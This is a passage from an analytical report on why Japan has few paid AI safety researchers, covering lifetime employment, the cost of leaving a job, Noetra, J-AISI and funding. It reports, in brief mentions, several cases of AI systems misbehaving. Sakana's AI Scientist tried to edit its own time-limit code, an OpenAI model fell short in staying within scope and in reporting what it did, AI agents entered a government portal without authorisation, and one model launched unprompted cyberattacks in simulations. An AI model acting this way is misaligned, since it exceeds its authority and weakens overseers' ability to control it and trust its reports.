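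Even if the reforms succeed, training new supervisors will take time. Someone who starts a three-year doctorate in April 2027 will finish in March 2030, only a year before the plan ends, and probably won't lead a group for some years after that. Existing professors could take on students much sooner. A group like Ishida's could also grow by hiring postdoctoral researchers, if someone funded them.

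## Does long-term employment in large firms keep engineers from moving?

Many regulars at AI Safety Tokyo already had careers in industry. To work on AI risk full-time, they would usually have to resign, and an engineer who resigns from a large Japanese firm may lose much more than a few months' pay.

### Hired without a job description

The labour-policy researcher Keiichiro Hamaguchi coined the terms "job-type" and "membership-type" for two kinds of employment. In job-type employment, which he considers normal outside Japan, a firm hires someone for a specified job and pays the rate for that job. In membership-type employment, the contract does not specify a job, and the employee does whatever work the firm assigns. Hamaguchi (2026) illustrates the difference in *「ジョブ型」とはどういうことか* ("What does 'job-type' mean?") with a story about the foreign students he taught from 2005 to 2008, mostly from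 governments and companies in Asia and Africa. They kept asking what a Japanese worker's job description said, and when he replied that Japanese workplaces had none, they asked how anybody managed to work.

The rest of the system follows from the blank contract. A firm that isn't filling a particular post can hire a class of new graduates at once and train them at work. Its personnel department chooses them because the firm is admitting long-term members. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that a firm's offer to a student counts as an employment contract, although the student does not start work or get paid until months later.

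Since the job doesn't set the pay, the firm needs another standard that employees will accept, so it uses length of service, adjusted by regular appraisals. It also rotates people between jobs, so they become experts in their own company more than in a trade, which makes it harder to get similar work elsewhere. In return they get security, because if a job disappears, the employer has to look for another post inside the firm before dismissing anyone.

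Retirement benefits add to the reward for staying. In a 2023 survey by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, about three-quarters of firms offered them. In a 2025 survey published by the ministry, 94 of 134 companies with a lump-sum scheme based the payment on points for factors such as job grade and years of service. In *Will the Japanese Long-Term Employment System Continue to be Maintained?*, Fujimoto (2024) explains that firms spend heavily on training graduates and need them to stay long enough for the firms to recover the cost.

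### Who stays and who leaves

Full-time employees had been with their employer for 12.7 years on average in June 2025, according to the labour ministry's summary of its annual wage survey, *「令和７（2025）年賃金構造基本統計調査」の結果を公表します* (2026). At large firms (1,000 or more employees), men averaged 15.9 years and women 11.1. At firms with 10 to 99 employees, men averaged 12.5 years and women 9.8.

Fujimoto compares countries by the share of employees who have spent ten years or more with the same employer, using figures from 2020 to 2022.

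| Country | Ten years or more with one employer |
|---|---|
| Italy | 48.6% |
| Japan | 46.8% |
| France | 42.6% |
| Germany | 39.2% |
| Britain | 30.6% |
| United States | 28.0% |
| South Korea | 21.3% |

Japan's figure excludes part-time workers, who tend to have shorter tenure, so the true gap with Europe is probably smaller. Long tenure is therefore not unique to Japan. Hamaguchi accepts this and argues that the real difference is in the employment contract. A German engineer with 12 years' service has spent those years in a recognised occupation, while a Japanese engineer may have spent them in several departments of one company.

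In Japan, about 80% of male university graduates aged 30 to 44 who had already worked for their employer for at least five years stayed for another ten, according to Kambayashi and Kato's *Long-term Employment in Japan* (2026). That rate showed no downward trend between 1982 and 2022, despite two severe recessions. Kambayashi and Kato used a government survey of more than a million people and compared, for example, the share of people who were 30 with 5 years' service in 2012 with the share who were 40 with 15 years' service in 2022. In an earlier comparison, *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* (2017), they found much less job stability among similar men in the United States.

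If 80% stay for ten years, about 2.2% leave each year. That is a low rate, but a small field doesn't need many people to leave. If Japan's large firms had 10,000 engineers capable of this research (an invented number), about 220 would leave in a typical year. Koskinen thinks Japan's AI safety groups could usefully hire about 35 researchers in 2027. Low mobility would keep those posts empty only if nearly everyone who left chose to do something else.

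Young graduates are much less likely to stay with one employer. Kambayashi and Kato found that, among men aged 20 to 24 with a degree and less than five years' service, the share who stayed with their employer for the next ten years fell from over 70% in 1982–92 to about 30% in 2012–22. Most of them settle into a stable job later, so a group that wanted to recruit Japanese engineers would probably do best to reach them in their twenties.

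### What had changed by 2026

Large firms now talk a good deal about job-type employment. In *AI 時代に求められるのは「ジョブ型」よりも「スキル型」雇用*, Shiraishi and Iwai (2026) of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute write that firms have introduced it only for some staff, and they call the usual result membership-type employment in a job-type style. According to Fujimoto, 80–90% of large and medium-sized companies still want to keep as many regular employees as possible in stable long-term jobs.

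The rewards for staying have shrunk, though, and an engineer who no longer expects promotion has less to lose by leaving. Among university graduates in their early forties, the share who were section managers fell from 32.3% in 1990 to 16.5% in 2021. Fujimoto also reports a 2020 survey where fewer than half of regular employees at firms with 300 or more staff saw their future as a manager or a specialist in the same company.

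The Kansai Economic Federation (2025), an employers' group, reports that side jobs are spreading too. They may matter more to AI safety than job-type contracts, because an engineer allowed to take outside work can do some paid research without resigning.

None of these statistics separates AI engineers or start-up employees from everyone else. *Research Report No.220*, from the government-backed labour institute JILPT, found that firms with long-term employment hire mid-career workers mainly to supplement their graduate intake or to gain niche expertise. Machine learning has presumably been such a niche, so AI engineers can probably change firms more easily than the averages suggest. Start-ups also offer jobs to people who have left seniority-based careers, and Ajay's employer pays for work on evaluating frontier models. But easier movement between firms only partly helps AI safety, because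 engineers who are willing to leave will also hear from start-ups that pay well.

### A year away from a large firm

Suppose that an engineer joined a large firm at 23 and resigns at 35 for a 12-month research grant. The labour ministry gives average pay at large firms for ages 35 to 39 as 386,300 yen a month. This is scheduled pay, so bonuses and overtime are left out of the calculation. The other assumptions are:

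- The grant pays exactly what the firm did.
- After the grant the engineer spends three months without income looking for a job, then works until 60.
- Pay at each age stays at its 2025 level.
- There is no tax and no discounting, so a yen lost at 59 counts as much as a yen lost at 36.

The search costs 1.2 million yen in lost pay. Splitting a career between two firms also reduces retirement benefits. According to the labour ministry, university graduates in managerial, office and technical jobs received an average of 20.4 million yen after 35 or more years, but only 10.2 million after 20 to 24, although their final monthly pay was almost the same. The engineer would serve 37 years by staying, but serves 12 years at one firm and nearly 24 at another by leaving. If both firms pay the same benefit per year of service, the engineer who leaves retires with 5.0 million yen less.

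If the engineer returns to a job that pays the large-firm average for their age, the total loss is 6.2 million yen, or 16 months' pay.

In the lower-pay case, the engineer can find work only at a medium-sized firm, with 100 to 999 employees, and earns the average pay for firms of that size until 60. That average is 322,300 yen a month at ages 35 to 39, 17% less than before. The difference adds up to 21.7 million yen over the rest of the career. The total loss is 27.9 million yen, or six years' pay, even if the smaller firm's retirement benefit is no worse.

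Koskinen's unofficial figures, taken from job advertisements, put pay for entry-level research jobs, mostly American, at about $80,000 to $110,000 a year. For the same choice in the United States, the comparison assumes a salary of $95,000, a grant that matches it and a three-month search. It also assumes that the engineer loses no retirement benefits and, in the lower-pay case, earns 17% less for three years before catching up, because American employers set pay by the job and care less about the gap.

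| Loss | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' job search | 1.2 million yen | $24,000 |
| Retirement benefits | 5.0 million yen | none |
| **Total with equal pay on return** | **6.2 million yen (16 months' pay)** | **$24,000 (3 months' pay)** |
| Lower pay after return | 21.7 million yen | $47,000 |
| **Total with lower pay on return** | **27.9 million yen (72 months' pay)** | **$71,000 (9 months' pay)** |

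Much of the contrast comes from assuming that only the American catches up. If the Japanese engineer also caught up after three years, the loss from lower pay would be 8.5 million yen, or 22 months' pay. If the first employer paid no retirement benefit to someone leaving at 35, either Japanese total would rise by 5.2 million yen. The wage gap between large and medium firms also reflects differences in who works there, and a good AI engineer might take no pay cut.

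By the ministry's separate figures for men and women, moving to a medium-sized firm lowers a man's lifetime pay by 26.6 million yen and a woman's by 10.2 million. The loss is smaller for women because their pay rises much less with age. An engineer with a graduate degree may earn more than the example assumes, since the labour ministry puts average pay for postgraduates aged 35 to 39 at 466,600 yen across firms of all sizes.

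A funder would need to offer a grant of 10.8 million yen, or about $66,000 at the exchange rate implied by Koskinen's figures, to cover a year's pay and the equal-pay loss. That is still less than the lowest American salary in his range. Compensating someone for a permanent pay cut would take about $200,000. The chance of never getting back to a comparable firm should therefore deter a Japanese engineer more than the year itself, which a funder could cover fairly cheaply.

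An employer could remove nearly all of this loss by holding the post open or lending the engineer to a research group. Large firms already lend middle-aged staff to subsidiaries and business partners, and J-AISI gets many of its staff on secondment.

### Reluctant engineers or missing jobs?

The most direct evidence comes from AI Safety Tokyo, which reported that some of its regular members wanted careers in safety but cared about job security and found few openings in Japan. The group had 13 regular members at the time, so probably fewer than a dozen people were in that position. It didn't say how many of them worked for large Japanese firms, and someone at Google's Tokyo office, for example, may never have had a membership-type contract.

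This evidence has two possible explanations. These engineers may be ready to leave for a decent job in AI safety that nobody offers, or they may like the idea of a safety career but be unwilling to accept almost anything less secure than what they have. Koskinen gives some support to the second explanation, since some independent researchers compared short grants with ordinary company jobs and found the grants too insecure. But a one-year grant is insecure in any country, and preferring a proper job to a grant doesn't show that someone would refuse a proper job in AI safety.

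A funder could test these explanations by advertising the same research post at the same pay as both a one-year and a three-year contract. If engineers from large firms applied for both, a lack of jobs had been the only obstacle. If they applied only for the longer one, short funding would be the obstacle. If hardly any applied for either, while foreign residents and freelancers did, the explanation based on long-term employment would look much stronger. Records of job offers that engineers had declined, with their reasons, would also help.

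For now, the lack of jobs seems a better explanation than long-term employment. There are almost no paid research posts outside government, so engineers' reluctance to leave their firms has had little effect so far. It may become a bigger obstacle once there are salaries to offer. The growth since 2023 is compatible with such reluctance, since volunteers don't have to resign from their jobs.

### Safety work by assignment

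Membership-type employment makes it easier to staff a new subject. A company that wants a safety team can assign its own engineers to it, without finding specialists outside or persuading anyone to risk a career. The engineers keep their pay, pension rights and place in the firm. The disadvantage is that the firm may rotate them to another department just as they become good at the work.

Firms also choose what the team studies, and they have most reason to study their own products. The internet company Rakuten has a full-time vacancy in Tokyo for an *AI Safety Technical Program Manager* in its Conversational Experiences Department, which suggests work on chatbot safety. The compliance jobs that AI Safety Tokyo hoped to hear about concern rules such as Japan's guidelines for business and the European Union's AI Act. Such work can overlap with catastrophic risk when it covers misuse or the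 behaviour of AI agents, but a company can comply with the rules without studying how people might lose control of a far more capable system.

Job titles can also mislead in the other direction. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a Tokyo job at the American AI company xAI under "AI safety & policy". The job was to detect and respond to attacks on the company's infrastructure, which is security engineering rather than research. The label is defensible because good security at a frontier lab could stop someone from stealing a dangerous model.

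Some company researchers do work on topics closer to catastrophic risk. Miyanishi, one of the organisers of the 2025 interpretability session, works for CyberAgent. An employee who can do such work on company time has a more secure position than a researcher on a short grant. Companies seldom publish the size of their research teams or what they work on, so the number of other employees with this freedom is unknown.

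## Does the lack of a domestic frontier lab explain the small field?

Frontier labs employ researchers to find out how their models could cause harm. Japan has no frontier lab of its own, so someone in Tokyo who wants one of these jobs usually has to move abroad or hope that a foreign lab will hire researchers at its Tokyo office.

### What a frontier lab provides

A frontier lab can fund safety research with the money it raises to build models, and it pays well. refresh.cv's *Anthropic*, a job-board page, lists a security research engineer job in the company's safeguards work in San Francisco at $320,000 to $405,000 a year. *Research Engineer・Research Scientist（Responsible AI）（HAN）* (2026), a listing by the recruiter Michael Page, offered 6 to 18 million yen (about $37,000 to $112,000) for research in Tokyo on the safety of Japanese language models at an unnamed firm. The top of the Japanese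 range is about a third of the bottom of the American one, although the jobs differ and San Francisco is much more expensive.

Staff at a lab can also study models that outsiders can't use. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, Astra 6.1, after internal tests. According to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. These shortcomings are close to the centre of research on loss of control, and for now only OpenAI and anyone it invites can study them in this model.

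Researchers outside the frontier labs can learn something from what the labs publish. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working attacks. OpenAI's safety report on the model also described a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. A researcher in Tokyo can read about this decline but would probably need to know how OpenAI trained the model to find its cause.

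Some people who learn this work at a lab leave to start their own organizations. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Paul Christiano left OpenAI the same year to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Officials in a country with a lab also have a company to regulate, which gives policy researchers someone to advise.

### Headquarters, branch office or remote access?

Most of these benefits don't strictly require a headquarters in the country.

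| Benefit | From a foreign lab's branch office | With no office in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid safety jobs | yes, if the company hires researchers there | a few remote jobs and contracts |
| Use of released models | yes | yes |
| Use of unreleased models | possibly, under the company's security rules | only for testers the company chooses |
| Staff who leave to found groups | yes, on a smaller scale | mainly people who return from abroad |
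| A local reason to worry | a little | yes, after an incident |
| Influence over training and release | seldom | only through governments |

Two former employees of Google's Tokyo office, David Ha and Llion Jones, co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023, though they set out to build new kinds of AI rather than study its dangers. Foreign branches can also do research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set up labs in Singapore, partly to speed up the development of frontier models. Constantin's *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026) says Anthropic followed in October 2026 and signed an agreement with the Singapore government on AI safety and model evaluation.

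Governments can get access to frontier models built in other countries. The British AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an American model, and found that in simulations it spontaneously carried out cyberattacks much more often than its predecessors. J-AISI has an agreement with Anthropic and could in principle do similar work.

Countries without a frontier lab can still have reason to worry about AI. Vanguard reports that OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health-statistics portal without authorisation, and that the company later apologised for responding badly. In Singapore, the heads of major financial institutions met the central bank in 2026 after Anthropic described how well its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. It is too early to tell whether events like these lead more people to become researchers or lead only to meetings.

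### Japanese models and the frontier

In September 2023 Scientific American's *Why Japan Is Building Its Own Version of ChatGPT* quoted Sam Passaglia, a physicist at the University of Tokyo who studied Japanese language models. He said the models were improving but were "far behind GPT-4", and that catching up was "just a question of resources".

Several Japanese organisations have since built larger models. In December 2024, NII released an open model with 172 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. SoftBank had built one with about 460 billion by 2025. The telecoms company NTT chose to build a smaller model, tsuzumi 2, which has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a single chip. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trained its PLaMo models from scratch.

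A model's size is a poor measure of its ability, and claims that Japanese models have caught up warrant caution. The venture investor Matt Cheng wrote in TechNode Global's *Japan's AI Sovereignty Experiment as Seen through Shisa.ai* that a three-person start-up had trained a 405-billion-parameter model on a par with GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Meta's freely available Llama 3.1 has the same number of parameters, so the team probably adapted it. Even if Cheng is right about the result, GPT-4 is an older model, released in March 2023.

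Japanese companies and officials act as if the gap is still wide. Large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. The industry ministry, METI, says it wants to help Japan catch up with the United States and China, as Nippon.com reports in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

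METI's first large attempt was GENIAC, which has helped developers obtain computing power since February 2024 and runs through NEDO, the ministry's research-funding agency. The projects in NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* include a very large model that handles images or sound as well as text, and specialised models for self-driving cars, anime, pharmacy and food retail. One project aims to greatly reduce invented facts in business uses that demand accuracy. AI inside (2025), which won support in two rounds, used the second to start work on a compact model that can listen and speak at the same time. In May 2026 the ministry and NEDO chose nine more projects on industrial data and two on robot models, according to *METI and NEDO back AI-Ready data and robotics models under GENIAC* (2026).

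GENIAC has therefore spread its support over many products, most of them narrow. This approach may suit Japanese industry, but it was unlikely to create a frontier lab.

### A trillion yen for robots

In 2026 the government put far more money into one project. It chose Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to build a domestic model for robots and other machines. Its 44 investors also include Sakana AI, Fujitsu and Rakuten (Mynavi News, *国産マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発へ ソフトバンクやソニーなど44社がNoetraに出資*, 2026). The government has promised up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. Noetra gets 387.3 billion yen in the first year, and later payments depend on progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026).

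According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), Noetra plans to start with a model for reasoning and Japanese text in fiscal 2026, add images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and develop AI that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. It also plans a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which is expected to open in June 2028.

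This is a large sum for Japan but a small one for a frontier developer. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026, nearly five times the aid that Noetra could receive over five years. Noetra's investors will add their own money. Its target for model size also looks modest. The Decoder reports a goal of roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade, and Asia Today's *日 'AI 국가연합' 출범…소프트뱅크·NEC·혼다·소니, 1조 파라미터 美中추격* notes that the leading models have already reached that size. Noetra might still lead the world in robotics, where Japanese factories have data that American labs lack.

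Safety barely features in the project's formal goals. NEDO expects to measure success with standard benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning, including reasoning about images and sound, according to the project's basic plan (*「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*). Outside experts will assess the models' performance every year and can recommend changes or an end to the project.

NEDO's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), gives seven criteria for choosing the winner, which cover fit with the project's purpose, performance targets, planning, the team's record, recruitment of outside talent, industrial use and publication. Applicants also had to explain how they would avoid infringing intellectual property, stop technology leaking abroad and handle risks such as a shortage of computing power. None of the criteria concerns what a hostile user could do with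 the finished model or how people would keep control of it.

The project has an academic branch for exploratory research, led by AIST, that could take up these questions. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that the branch will involve 13 institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, and cover five themes, including image generation and coordination between people and robots. AIST has people who know at least the product-safety side of the subject from its safety-evaluation project, which was due to end in March 2026.

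Noetra also plans to release its trained weights, the parameter values that make up a finished model, to users in Japan, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Alignment researchers in Japan could then study the internals of a large domestic model, which customers of a closed American model can't do. But a developer can't reliably take weights back once many companies have copies, so Noetra would have to find dangerous abilities before the release. This gives it a practical reason to employ people who can test for them.

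### The safety work of Japanese developers

NII's shared safety test does not cover loss of control. The unnamed firm that advertised through Michael Page wants a researcher to identify risks, develop countermeasures and publish papers. This is safety research, but the advertisement concerns the reliability and security of language models in general.

Sakana AI has published something closer to the concerns of alignment researchers, partly by accident. *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper by the company and its academic partners, describes a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote them up. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to change the code that set the limit. The paper reports this and recommends running such systems in a restricted environment. This was a small, harmless example of an AI system working around a constraint its developers had set.

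Sakana AI's business isn't focused on catastrophic risk. Its job post *ビジネス職(Project Manager, Cybersecurity, Finance)* describes selling AI-based cybersecurity to banks and other companies. Better defences could reduce the harm from a dangerous model, so this work overlaps a little with catastrophic risk. Another post, *Software Engineer (Defense and Intelligence)*, requires Japanese nationality, which would exclude many of the foreign residents in Japan's AI safety groups.

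Smaller firms have done some of the most relevant hiring, and two of them, Citadel AI and Noeon Research, didn't need a Japanese frontier lab to begin their work. In May 2026 Citadel AI, a Tokyo company that sells tools for testing AI, advertised a post researching the safety and reliability of frontier systems (*AI Research Engineer*, 2026). Applicants had to live in Japan but didn't need Japanese. Citadel AI has also worked with AIST, NEDO and others on safety guidelines for multimodal and generative AI, according to Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026). Noeon Research, which is developing interpretable AI, has about 30 people.

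### The jobs on offer in Tokyo

Anthropic had offices in Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney before it opened one in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). Anthropic's job openings in Tokyo give some idea of what a branch office is for.

| Vacancy in Tokyo | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Applied AI engineer | engineering |
| Revenue strategy and operations lead | sales |
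| Product support specialist | customer support |
| Recruiter for sales and related staff | hiring |
| Transaction principal | business |
| External affairs | policy |
| Compute country lead | data centres |

Anthropic posted the first four jobs in March 2026, as *Applied AI Engineer*, *Revenue Strategy & Operations Lead, Japan*, *Product Support Specialist* and *GTM Recruiter APAC*. The transaction principal job appeared on a refresh.cv list of 379 openings. None of the seven jobs is in safety research. But the advertisement for the policy post, Anthropic's *External Affairs Japan*, mentions AI safety and technical colleagues in Tokyo, so the office may already have had staff whose work can't be inferred from the vacancies.

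OpenAI has had a Tokyo office since April 2024, and Google has employed AI researchers in the city for years. It is unclear whether either company employs anyone there to work on catastrophic risk.

Even a very large investment by a foreign lab might bring few researchers. Anthropic is seeking a compute country lead for Japan, who would help it bring several gigawatts of computing capacity online, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Compute Country Lead, Japan for Multi-Gigawatt Remit*. If each of Noetra's chips needs 3 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the machine, Noetra's whole centre will use about 80 megawatts. Two gigawatts would be about 24 times as much. But managers in San Francisco would hire the project's specialists, and a data centre needs electricians and technicians far more than alignment researchers.

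### Would a Japanese lab have made the difference?

The argument for this explanation is that a domestic lab could have removed several obstacles at once. It could have paid enough to draw engineers from other firms. Its safety staff could have worked in Japanese and trained younger colleagues, some of whom would later have left to start research groups. A lab owned by large Japanese companies could also have taken staff on secondment, sparing them much of the career risk of changing jobs. Noetra already relies on secondment, and Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) says the company is lending it members of the PLaMo team. Noetra could staff a safety team in the same way.

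However, much of the world's safety research takes place outside frontier labs. The non-profit FAR.AI started in July 2022, and had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 academic papers when it posted *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, uses its own computing cluster to study honesty and hidden backdoors in language models. According to EuroSafeAI's *We're Hiring*, the Swiss non-profit works with Google DeepMind and studies cases where AI might act against its developers' intentions.

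As a rough check, McAleese estimates that the field has 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide. If frontier labs employed a third of them, which is only an assumption, about 730 would work elsewhere. Japan's 2.5 paid posts would then be 0.34% of the total outside the labs, compared with 0.23% of the whole field. Japan produces 1.7% of articles on broad AI safety, and for its share of posts outside the labs to be that high, the labs would have to employ about 950 of the 1,100. Most of the 1,100 work at specialist organisations, so the missing lab jobs alone can't explain the sevenfold gap between Japan's share of articles and its share of posts.

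The calculation leaves out a lab's indirect effects, which may be larger. CAIS is in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a non-profit there can recruit former lab employees and ask current ones for advice. Its researchers may also raise money more easily from people who made their fortunes in AI. Japan had none of these advantages. Still, the Japanese field has grown since 2023 without a frontier lab, and other countries without one also do safety research.

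A domestic lab might also have hired very few people to work on catastrophic risk. A company trying to catch up has to show investors and ministers that its models are improving, and Noetra's later funding depends on that. The lab's managers could also argue that foreign models with similar abilities have been in use for years without a disaster, so studying extreme risks would gain little. This argument is weaker for models that control machinery, because years of safe use as a chatbot are weak evidence of how a model will behave in a robot. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in use by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

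Asia Today reports that in April 2026 Noetra's founders expected to have about 100 AI developers. If 5% of them worked on catastrophic risk, the team of five would be tiny by American standards, but it would triple the number of paid posts that Koskinen expects outside government in 2027. The project could afford many more. One per cent of its first year's public money is about 3.9 billion yen, which would pay about 320 researchers for a year at 12 million yen each, the middle of the salary range in the Michael Page advertisement.

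## Why has neither private nor government money paid for the work?

Japan's government spends heavily on AI. Its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 included 438 billion yen for AI measures, up from 165 billion a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's budget summary. The supplementary money for J-AISI and related work came to 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million). Koskinen thinks the AI safety groups outside government need another $2.1 million (roughly 330 million yen) for 2027, but neither officials nor private donors have offered it so far.

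### What the $2.1 million would buy

Koskinen reached this figure by estimating how many people each group could usefully employ and refining the spreadsheet with others who knew different parts of the community. The gap is the difference between what each group expects to have in fiscal 2027 and what it would need for the plan he considers most effective, so it depends on his judgement of how large the groups should be. A more cautious funder could accept all his facts and still prefer to pay for 10 posts rather than 44.

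Koskinen puts an average mid-career researcher's salary in Japan at 6.5 million yen, or $40,000, and the full cost to the employer at about $60,000. The same calculation gives $105,000 to $140,000 for an entry-level researcher in the United States, so his total of $2.1 million would pay for only 15 to 20 people there. That total looks slightly low, because 41.5 extra full-time posts at $60,000 each would cost about $2.5 million, but he may expect some staff to earn less than a researcher. Experienced machine-learning engineers could want more than 6.5 million yen, since the Tokyo job advertised through Michael Page paid up to 18 million.

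Koskinen estimates that $426,000 would be enough to remove the groups' operational bottlenecks, but he would probably change his plan if nobody offered more. He would take such a small sum as a bad sign for funding after 2027. If the money fell somewhat short of $2.1 million, he would first cut the two research grants in his budget, because he expects more from a mix of small organisations than from a large bet on research. A partly successful appeal might therefore pay for organisers and teachers before many researchers.

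### Twenty-odd applications

By August 2026, people close to Koskinen had submitted about 20 to 25 grant applications that year. Only tiny ones for event venues had succeeded, though some of the others may still have been pending.

This poor result doesn't show that funders treat Japan worse than other countries. If an application normally has a one-in-ten chance of winning a substantial grant, 22 applications will all fail about 10% of the time. If the normal chance is one in five, they will all fail less than 1% of the time. These figures assume the applications are independent, but several may have come from the same person. Koskinen hopes that funding will become less scarce after a rumoured stock-market listing by Anthropic. This hope suggests that money is tight for applicants everywhere.

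Koskinen also collected people's reasons for failing to get grants or for not applying. The five most common, in his order, were:

1. Applying takes too much time. Getting a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours in total.
2. The odds seem too low. People expect to need ten or more applications, and other people's failures discourage them.
3. They know few funders. Many have heard only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund.
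4. Their plans are unclear. Some volunteers who want to go full-time haven't had time to work out what they would do.
5. Some people can't legally or practically accept foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking problems, and no Japanese organisation has been able to receive the money for them.

The first two reasons make each other worse. At Japanese research pay, 200 hours of work are worth about $4,000, which is reasonable to put into an application for a year's salary if the applicant is likely to get it. But 200 hours is five full working weeks, or most of a year for a volunteer with five free hours a week, and few people will give up that much time if they expect to get nothing.

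Koskinen gives no numbers for the five reasons, so we can't tell whether the visa and banking problems affect two people or twenty. More money would do little about the fourth reason, because funders should turn down a plan they can't understand.

By 2023, the two funders that applicants know best had both supported projects in Japan. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported the alignment conference, and Coefficient Giving had supported EA Japan's translations. An event and translations are sensible things to fund first in a country with few researchers, but they do not give anyone a research career.

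Koskinen says little about Japanese philanthropy. He names no Japanese foundation and expects any new money to come from foreign funders or J-AISI. A Japanese donor could read applications in Japanese and avoid the problems of sending money from abroad. But according to Koskinen, the Japanese public has hardly heard of existential risk from AI, and the same is presumably true of wealthy people. Japan also had few effective altruists and no frontier lab whose staff might have become donors.

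### Researchers who had no career to protect

The trained researchers who came from overseas and then left the field are the best evidence that money matters. They had already chosen to work on AI safety, and most had no career at a Japanese university or company to protect, so the explanations based on such careers can't account for their departure.

Koskinen has spoken to only about a third of Japan's AI safety community, so he extrapolates from the dozen people he knows who left to between 24 and 48. This assumes that people he hasn't met leave at a similar rate. The estimate could be too high, because English-speaking newcomers are especially likely to find AI Safety Tokyo and meet its directors. It could also be too low if some people left before they met anyone. If even 24 of them had stayed, Japan would have about 84 researchers instead of about 60.

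The lack of funding may still not be specific to Japan. According to Koskinen, these people left the field altogether. Someone with a strong record could presumably have looked for a funded post in London or Berkeley, and those who looked and found nothing had a problem that moving to Japan didn't cause. Others may have wanted to live in Japan more than to work on AI safety. Many beginners in other countries also try independent research for a few months and give up, and Koskinen has no comparable figure for them.

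He has also spoken to dozens of people in the field who would rather live in Japan than in the United States or London if the route to funding were clearer. So far, they have only stated a preference. If several of those who already have jobs abroad applied for well-funded posts in Tokyo, it would be hard to blame a lack of good candidates, because other employers have already judged their work worth paying for.

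### An office inside an agency

J-AISI has far more money than the volunteer groups, but less freedom to spend it than its budget suggests. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which METI and the Digital Agency oversee. The Cabinet Office coordinates its policy across 12 ministries and agencies and five public bodies, including RIKEN, NII and AIST. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that its many layers of governance make it hard to act quickly.

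The government did not set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) to do research. Its *Overview of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025) states that it "is not an R&D organization". Its tasks were to study evaluation methods and standards for the government, connect companies and researchers, and work with similar institutes abroad. Kenji Hiramoto, then its secretary general, told Mynavi News that developers want to innovate without worry and users want to know which products they can trust. He saw J-AISI's job as building an evaluation system to meet both needs.

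The institute's definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security, transparency and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks. Officials could treat loss of control as a physical risk, but the definition doesn't require them to. In its draft plan of April 2026, the Cabinet Office gives the institute the purpose of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. One of the three missions under that purpose is to prevent incidents that threaten lives, property or national security. The institute could therefore work on catastrophic risks, although its mandate is mainly about adoption and competitiveness.

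Recent legislation has expanded this mandate without changing its main aim. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI, and J-AISI gives technical advice on subjects such as deepfakes and copyright. The AI Basic Plan, adopted by the Cabinet under the act in December 2025, called for doubling the institute's staff immediately and for technical evaluation of AI models.

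The Cabinet revised the plan on 14 July 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. According to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*, the new version calls for substantially expanding J-AISI's capabilities because of the growing danger of cyberattacks. This brings the institute closer to working on catastrophic risk, since a model that can attack computer systems could do enormous damage. But the institute could become very good at cyber defence without employing anyone to study whether an AI system would resist correction.

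### Where the 8.8 billion yen goes

The new sum of 8.8 billion yen is about 23 times the 380 million yen that J-AISI received in the previous year's supplementary budget. It is still small compared with the 387.3 billion yen that the government is giving Noetra in its first year, as *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports. The Japan News' *AI Safety Agency to Triple Staff to Bolster Defenses Against ‘Backdoors’* (2025) describes the 8.8 billion yen as money for strengthening J-AISI "and other measures", so the institute may not control all of it.

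The Cabinet Office lists four uses:

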